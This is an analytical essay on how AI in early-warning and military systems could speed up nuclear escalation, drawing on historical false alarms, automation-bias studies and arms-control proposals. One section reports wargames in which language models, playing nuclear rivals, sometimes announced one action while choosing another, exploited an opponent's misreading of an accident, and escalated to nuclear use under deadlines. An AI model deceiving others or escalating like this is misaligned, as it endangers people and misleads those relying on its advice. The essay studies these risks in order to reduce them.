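In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Days later a drone reportedly attacked another near Orsk, roughly 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. An American official told the paper that the sites had not supported the war, and worried that Russia might see the strikes as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The two officials disagreed about what the radars did even though their countries were close partners, and Russia had no obvious reason to accept that Ukraine hit the radars only because they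 monitored its drones and missiles.

Losing a radar affects the false-alarm calculation because, if a satellite reports missiles from a direction that no radar covers, Russian officers have one alarm instead of two. In the earlier example, this is the difference between 9 and 99 per cent. The officers can wait and risk losing missiles, or act on much weaker evidence. The Armavir station looks south, away from the polar route that American land-based missiles would take, so the damage did not stop Russia from detecting its main threat. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its doctrine already allowed this before the 2024 revision.

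No public evidence shows that AI chose these targets. But a network that ranks radars by the danger they pose to drones could easily put an early-warning station near the top, unless someone has recorded its nuclear role and the software takes it into account. Wrong descriptions can also stay in a target database for a long time, as happened with the school in Minab.

In the United States too, Hayes explains, the same infrared satellites and control station serve both regional commanders and the nuclear warning system, though the reports travel over separate networks. As of 2011, mobile stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received data directly from the satellites. An enemy in a conventional war would gain by blinding the satellites, because they help American forces shoot down its missiles. Washington might see the same attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Chambers and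 colleagues warn that such damage would make it harder to understand the situation just when a nuclear decision might arise.

Data from conventional systems can also influence nuclear decisions unnoticed. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, wrote for the Arms Control Association that AI in ordinary intelligence software may shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowledge. They may then treat a report from that software as independent support for a missile alarm when both use some of the same data.

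### Missiles that could carry either warhead

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and neither radar nor infrared satellites can detect which is inside. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani institute CISS, argues that Pakistan could not safely assume that a BrahMos in flight was conventional. India is not known to have nuclear warheads for the missile, but Pakistani officers cannot confirm that from a radar track. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who made a similar argument about the American Tomahawk in 2022 and who thought the uncertainty might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. The United States had retired its nuclear Tomahawks about a decade earlier, so the problem can persist on suspicion alone.

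AI cannot determine whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead by analysing radar data faster, but it might help by combining other clues, such as which unit fired the missile and whether guards had moved warheads from storage. Those clues have to arrive before the launch, so this is a task for strategic warning.

The size of the attack is often the most useful clue. One missile or a dozen cannot disarm a country with nuclear weapons at many sites, so its government can usually wait to see what kind of warhead explodes, unless the attack is aimed at the leaders themselves. Nur Khan is in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, which may be why Sanaullah found those seconds so alarming.

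Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that the constant risk of misperception limited how Pakistan could respond with conventional forces. The ambiguity evidently encouraged caution this time, but the same government might judge differently if many missiles were heading for its nuclear bases.

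### AI in warning systems in 2026

American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track missiles, while people interpret the results. Agahi reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Software could also compare an infrared signal with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor.

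In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a more ambitious system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" would combine data from many sources into a continuously updated picture of threats. The unit said that existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart. The request does not mean that the armed forces have such a system, or that they would let it replace separate confirmation by satellite and radar.

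The Space Force is also replacing its sensors. Albon reports that it retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026 and is preparing to field a new generation. This is a natural time to add AI, but a difficult one, because developers cannot be sure that software trained on data from the old sensors will work as well with the new ones.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis and decision support. Both statements can be true because AI can inform nuclear commanders from outside the formal command system. Shanahan expected AI to reach the systems around nuclear command first, and the Pentagon's new project could supply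 information to commanders in this way.

The public evidence on China consists mostly of research papers and military journals. Richter and Tom report that some Chinese analysts hope AI will separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. In 2021, an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper warned against automated retaliation. Neither source shows what software Chinese warning centres use.

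Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have said little in public about AI in their warning systems. India and Pakistan have the hardest choice, because missiles can cross their border in minutes. Software could assess an attack in that time, but leaders would have little chance to discuss it. A government that wants its leaders to deliberate before responding must therefore be able to absorb a first strike and decide afterwards.

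## How haste and machine error can lead to escalation

A shortage of time does not start a war unless somebody reacts to it wrongly. The last premise of the argument is that leaders who are hurried and unsure of the facts will do so more often. This could happen in four ways:

- A person accepts a false output from a machine.
- Automated systems on opposing sides react to each other before anyone can intervene.
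- Leaders who expect to be short of time delegate authority, or put weapons on a hair trigger, in advance.
- One side takes a limited action and the other reads it as the start of something larger.

### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens there showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

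Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Real submarine missiles might have arrived in less than 14 minutes. But NORAD's own displays showed no attack, its sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers on the various screens were inconsistent. The crews stood down within minutes. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip that had put 2s into routine messages where the number of missiles should have been zero.

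The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the fault was in the sensor itself. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to report within minutes, before ground radars could confirm or contradict the satellites. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, because he distrusted the new satellites and reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had evidently registered as rocket exhaust.

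Petrov later told the BBC that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, and that another officer on the same shift would probably have passed it on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, and their radars would have shown no missiles. But in the minutes before radar could check the alarm, they would have believed that an attack was probably under way. Relations with the United States were already very bad, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

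### Why past escapes are weak evidence of safety

None of these alarms led to a launch, which might suggest that the safeguards work. But four escapes (counting the repeated fault of June 1980) tell us little about the odds. If each alarm had carried a 50 per cent chance of war, all four would still have ended harmlessly one time in 16. By the usual 95 per cent standard, *n* escapes in a row rule out only a risk per alarm greater than

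1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This comes to 53 per cent for four escapes and is still 14 per cent for 20. The absence of nuclear war between two nuclear powers since 1949 is similarly weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding such a war for those 77 years.

The record of alarms is also biased, because an alarm that had ended in a large nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Anyone able to look back will find mostly alarms that did not end that way, whether the system was safe or lucky. Governments also keep some incidents secret. The known alarms happened when the superpowers were not fighting each other, and officers would find it harder to dismiss the same signals during a conventional war.

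The way these false alarms were resolved is more informative than their number. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the warnings within minutes against sensors that did not share the fault. Those two alarms were several steps short of war. In 1983, much more depended on one man's judgement. The cases give good reason to keep independent sensors and people willing to doubt what they see on a screen, but they do not show that the risk of accidental war was high.

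### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews had less time and weaker checks than Petrov. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no link to its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

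On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, that order was enough to make it fire. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Nobody had decided to shoot at that target, and the mistake lay partly in a setting that somebody had chosen earlier.

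The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software because a heavy missile attack would leave no time for anything else. No such attack came in the Iraq war, when Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Nearly everything the batteries detected was friendly, so an error, however rare, was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. Most nuclear alarms are likewise false because real attacks are so rare.

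### A false report about a Chinese ship

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a similar error that involved another nuclear power. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

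ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) shows how the mistake got so far. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format, and evidently nothing in this one showed them that its central claim came from a chatbot.

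The account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. Still, people were in charge at every stage, and they nearly failed to catch the error. Unlike the missile crews, they presumably had hours to check.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave bad advice.

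When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that professional pilots make such errors in simulators. Skitka's group later found that adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors, which is worrying for nuclear procedures that rely on two people checking each other. Telling participants that they would have to answer for their accuracy did reduce the errors.

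*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on something close to what Petrov had to do, withholding belief from a confident machine. The 3,132 participants faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

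These results show how little protection people give when the AI fails, and that protection is the reason for keeping a person in a warning centre. Because the AI's advice was always wrong, the results do not show that AI makes people less accurate overall.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI slightly tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. An officer briefly introduced to a new system may therefore be a greater risk than one who has never seen it.

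Unlike students and survey respondents, trained missile-warning officers practise for false alarms and know what a mistake could lead to. There is little public data on how they respond to AI. At a European Leadership Network (2026) workshop, military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked with a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis that included AI-assisted inputs. The aim was to discuss how bias arises, which is useful but does not provide an error rate.

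### Too much information

Leaders can also make mistakes when every report they receive is true. Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that current AI could help cause such a war by overwhelming decision-makers during a crisis. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin works on technology and security.

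Slovic and Lin point out that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than anyone can digest them. In Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack, the president has about seven minutes to decide. If ten AI-written summaries arrive in that time, the president has 42 seconds to read each one and no time to talk to advisers. More information helps only if somebody selects what matters, and if AI does this, the president may not know what it left out.

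Attention also narrows under pressure. According to Slovic and Lin, people focused on an immediate aim, such as saving troops or stopping an attack, can neglect larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as ruined harvests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. If President Kennedy had had only minutes to decide, he might have had to choose from those early options.

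### Horowitz's three periods

Whether people trust AI too much may depend on how long they have used it. Horowitz describes a life cycle that begins with an automation bias period, when people trust AI too much. After the first failures comes a trust gap period, when they distrust it. In a third, calibrated period, experience brings trust into line with performance.

The greatest danger to stability comes in the automation bias period, when a military might rely on software to detect missile launches, or take risks in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance. The trust gap, in which militaries distrust technology that works, can also be harmful. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A modern equivalent is an officer who ignores software that has correctly identified an alarm as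 false. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust may nonetheless be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

The false report about the Chinese ship fits the automation bias period well. But Horowitz acknowledges that the model is notional. Militaries may not move through the periods in order, since an accident can turn a whole bureaucracy against a technology. Frequent software updates could also keep users from reaching the calibrated period, because what they learned about one version's faults may not apply to the next. Users of nuclear warning systems also get almost no practice with the event that matters most.

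### When automated forces meet

Automated systems on opposing sides could also escalate a clash even if nobody believed anything false. Suppose each side answers an attack with one 20 per cent larger. After 20 exchanges, the attacks are about 38 times their original size. If people take six hours over each reply, reaching that point takes five days, and leaders have time to telephone each other. Machines that reply every ten seconds would reach it in just over three minutes.

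If each reply is instead 20 per cent smaller than the last, the attacks shrink to about 1 per cent of their original size after 20 exchanges, however fast the machines are. Whether a fight grows therefore depends on the rules that each side has given its machines. Speed removes the chance to stop a fight that is already growing.

In a real example from financial markets, American share prices fell steeply within minutes on 6 May 2010 as automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales. An exchange then paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Opposing armed forces have no shared institution that can pause both sides' systems in this way.

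The main wargame on this subject is from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues had experts play a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes an action that it does not expect to be seen as escalatory. The study also suggested that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempt to de-escalate.

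A single wargame can show that a chain of events is plausible but not how likely it is, and its outcome depends on the capabilities its designers gave the machines. There is no publicly known case of two countries' automated forces setting off a war this way. AI Frontiers argues that the first direct clash between military AI systems will probably happen in a real confrontation, because no country will reveal its true capabilities beforehand. Until then, each side can test its software only against its guess about the other's.

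### Delegated authority and the Soviet Perimeter system

A leader who expects to have no time in a crisis can decide beforehand what to do, for example to launch on warning or to let officers fire if they lose contact with the capital. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Most accounts add that rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. According to Horowitz, experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether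 the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

In most accounts of Perimeter, a person still had to act, so it is a poor example of a machine that could start a war on its own. It may have reduced the pressure to fire early. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that its designers wanted to give Soviet leaders a reason to wait when a warning was ambiguous, since retaliation would follow even if the leaders died. The risk was that the sensors might register some other disaster as a nuclear attack while communications happened to be down.

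Automation might also appeal to an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but that this reason for holding back doesn't apply to a computer. They tested this argument on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. All participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. The warning was either a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

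Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three samples gave at least some evidence that automation strengthened a threat further, though the paper calls this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with vague threats, automated ones led members of the public to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending. Members of the public also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but members of parliament did not.

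Automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible, but it adds the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a NATO government values saving Estonia at 10 and expects to lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. It will back down if it puts the chance of a strike above 1 per cent. It will therefore resist a Russian leader's threat that it thinks has a 0.5 per cent chance of being carried out, but give in to an automated one if it puts the chance at 5 per cent. However, if the machine has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, and Russia would lose 1,000 in retaliation, then Russia expects to lose 10 by switching it on. That cancels the gain if Russia also values taking Estonia at 10.

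Russia would also have to convince others that the machine existed and that nobody could turn it off. This would be hard to prove, for the same reason that a state can't easily prove how good its targeting software is. The survey simply told respondents that the system was automated, so it may exaggerate how well such threats would work. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz still consider the temptation serious. They distinguish this kind of offensive threat from Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation.

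### Limited actions that look like larger ones

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and it took several minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

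The radars had worked properly, but the rocket's purpose was misjudged. Better detection would not have helped, but a system that linked the notice to the radar track might have. Purpose is also hard to judge when a conventional attack damages a radar or satellite that also gives nuclear warning. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly reports that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as hostile preparation. The crews might have moved the launchers only because they feared an attack.

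### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have begun to simulate such misunderstandings with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Work from 2024 found that several models, now obsolete, tended to escalate and were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

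Payne also built in accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and only the side that had the accident could tell it from a deliberate move. Some models exploited this uncertainty. After one accident, Gemini planned to take advantage of its opponent's belief that it was more reckless than it was.

Deadlines coincided with large changes in the models' behaviour. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. The win rates below exclude games that models played against copies of themselves.

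| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2, games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 was passive when it had plenty of time. With a deadline approaching, it escalated sharply and often won, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. This supports the claim that time pressure leads to escalation, but the sample is small. If deadlines had made no difference, there would still have been about a 3 per cent chance of its six losses including all four of its open-ended games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The deadlines marked the point after which a losing side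 could no longer recover, which is a different kind of pressure from having seven minutes to judge an alarm.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the ladder's eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

In 95 per cent of the paper's games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats. Press coverage made the results sound worse, and AI Frontiers repeats the widespread claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

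A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make actions more severe, never milder. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps in severity. This is a fair criticism of the totals, but it matters less for misperception, because a real accident, such as an unauthorised launch, would also tend to look aggressive.

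Such simulations provide little evidence of how likely governments are to start a nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences, played a game that rewarded winning, and had no generals, allies or families to argue with them. They were also trained on decades of human writing about strategy, so a model that reasons like Schelling is weak evidence that Schelling was right. Payne thinks simulations need to be checked against known patterns of human reasoning before strategists rely on them.

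Payne's results are more informative about the risk of using a language model as an adviser. A model that looks cautious in tests without a deadline may recommend something very different when the prompt contains one, and a government would want to know this before a crisis. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested and may not behave the same way, but models still need to be tested under different time limits.

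### Replies to the argument

Horowitz doubts that leaders will hand nuclear decisions to software, partly because they generally dislike losing control. AI Frontiers adds that politicians would hardly let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, although secret projects might not appear in published requests.

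This is a good reply to the fear that governments will automate nuclear launches, but it does not help much with false reports. The officials who nearly sent troops onto the Chinese ship had full control of the decision, and AI Frontiers itself expects AI to make war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and speed.

Leaders whose retaliatory forces will survive an attack can wait to find out whether a doubtful alarm is real. Being able to wait is probably the best protection against a false nuclear warning, but a conventional commander has less of it, because the aircraft or missiles under their command may be destroyed within ten minutes.

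Relying on slower human judgement also leads to mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner only about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but under stress the crew reported that it was descending to attack. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the computers more.

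Unlimited time does not guarantee good judgement either. Slovic and Lin describe the survey of nearly 3,000 American adults in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Respondents read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike that would end it sooner and save American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it. Support was only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, in a separate group told it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many.

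The researchers then showed both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent, because killing 100,000 looked moderate by comparison. All the respondents had accurate figures, and no missiles were in the air. An AI system could have the same effect by including a worse option in a list it drew up for a president, even if everything in the list was true.

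## Agreements and safeguards that could reduce the risk

Governments can arrange for leaders to have more time and better evidence when they receive a list of options, though no agreement can ensure that they read it wisely. Most of the proposals are confidence-building measures. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Because they don't change either side's weapons, governments can agree to them more easily than to limits on weapons, but can also drop them more easily.

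### Making force balances clearer

The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for Europe and North America, requires states to announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops 42 days ahead and to invite observers if 13,000 or more take part. Russia has largely stopped applying it. Even if every state complied, the rules would miss much of what matters in a networked force. For example, an exercise in which 20 people using Maven do the work of 2,000 would fall far below both thresholds.

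States could exchange information on what their networks do, such as which steps software performs in the kill chain, where a person must approve, how many targets a headquarters can process in a day, and whether the target database marks nuclear early-warning radars as off limits. A state could disclose this without revealing its radio frequencies or the objects its software mistakes for tanks. Observers at an exercise could check some of the information, for instance by timing how long an artillery battery takes to fire after a drone detects a target.

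Even rough answers would slow an arms race driven by worst-case planning. In the Lanchester example, A prepared for an effectiveness of 0.8 and B for 0.5, so each full round of the race multiplied both forces by √(0.8/0.5), an increase of about 26 per cent. If an exchange of information narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.7, each round would add only about 8 per cent.

The main objection is that states would stage demonstrations to impress observers, who would see the network working in favorable conditions, without jamming, and might overrate it. No rival powers are known to exchange such information about their networks.

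Governments could also limit where forces are or how they behave, rather than how many there are. China could agree to keep its converted J-6 fighters at inland airfields, and satellites could check that they stayed there. The aircraft could fly back within hours, so the threat to Taiwan would remain. But their return would be a visible sign of preparation, which China can now avoid giving because the aircraft are already near the strait.

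An accident can cause limits on behaviour to collapse. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, write that Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German aircraft went off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could end a period of restraint in the same way.

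### Why software is hard to verify

Missile treaties rely on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

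Limits on military software are hard to verify because software has no physical signature for inspectors to detect. An inspector who watches an army delete a forbidden program learns little, because a copy may exist on another computer. The army can also install a different version as soon as the inspector leaves, which is far quicker than building another missile. To prove that a program complies, the army has to show it to people who may be looking for its flaws.

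Fujimoto and Benz write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so even full access would not let inspectors rule this out. Payne's wargames show how a test could mislead them, because an inspector who tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have found it passive.

Lamberth and Scharre discuss four ways around these problems:

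| What to check | Why it might work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software, through intrusive inspection and constant monitoring | A device on the weapon reports any change to the program | A routine update just before a war could look like a violation |
| The weapon's size, range or payload | Outsiders can measure these, and owners can't change them quickly | The limit also covers weapons without AI |
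| The weapon's behaviour near other forces | The other side can see it directly | An update can change it overnight, and outsiders cannot watch nuclear command software at work |
| The chips that train large models | Chips are physical, and few companies can make the best ones | A trained model needs far fewer chips and is easy to copy |

Limits on chips would also become less effective over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy on one image recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, a program that took 1,600 chips to train would take 100 chips three years later. Even at the start, such limits would not constrain the small models that aim gun turrets.

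The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. After decades of negotiation it still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still. Lamberth and Scharre are somewhat more hopeful, because they find that states keep agreements mainly out of fear that others will retaliate in kind. If they are right, an agreement can survive without inspectors as long as each side would notice a serious violation.

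### Gaining time

A government gains the most time by planning to absorb an attack before it retaliates. The Arms Control Association urges nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. In Blair's timeline, an American president who relied on submarines at sea would no longer face the seventeenth-minute deadline.

Critics, including Chambers and colleagues, reply that a rival has more reason to attack silos if the missiles are certain to remain in them. A rival also can't verify that a state has given up launching on warning, because the missiles could still launch within minutes of an order. But much of the benefit does not depend on what the rival believes, because a state that stops planning to launch on warning is less likely to start a war over a false alarm. The United States nonetheless keeps the option, and China appears to be moving towards it.

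Separating conventional from nuclear command links would reduce entanglement. If the United States had separate satellites for nuclear warning, an enemy could blind its conventional satellites in a regional war without seeming to prepare a nuclear strike. But separate satellites cost more, and an enemy might feel freer to attack the conventional ones. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its sensors and weapons instead included integrating nuclear command and communications.

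Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The agreement is separate from New START and did not expire with it. China is not a party. India and Pakistan have had an agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Notification helps only if the message reaches the radar crew, which did not happen in 1995. An attacker could also announce a test as cover for an attack.

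Hotlines are more useful for ending a fight than for judging an alarm. Indian and Pakistani generals used theirs to agree on the ceasefire of May 2025, but no call could have helped in the 30 to 45 seconds that Sanaullah described. The other side may also refuse to answer, as China did when the US defence secretary called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government whose AI system has fired by mistake may be unable to explain why, or to promise that it won't happen again.

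In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, the Chinese defence ministry said in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that work on the memorandum was slow because of disagreements within the American administration.

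The two governments had also resumed talking about AI in general. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September talks their first AI dialogue, although their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

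### What "human control" guarantees

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. Scharre and Depp add that the Pentagon does not currently treat putting AI into nuclear operations as a priority, although it has made some progress, for example in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

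The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising to keep human control over all actions critical to informing nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out. Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge.

The difference in wording matters because a person can have full authority and still have no way to catch an error. In the earlier case, one AI model reads both the satellite and the radar data and repeats every false alarm. An officer who sees only the model's conclusion would see much the same display each time and have no basis for telling real alarms from false ones. The chance that any given alarm was real would still be 9 per cent, even though a human was in control throughout.

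Petrov and the American officers of 1979 did better because they had knowledge that did not come from the faulty system. Human control is therefore most useful when the person has evidence from outside the system and time to consult it, which is why independent sensor channels are so important. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also questions what meaningful control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments.

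A newer pledge also covers conventional war. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

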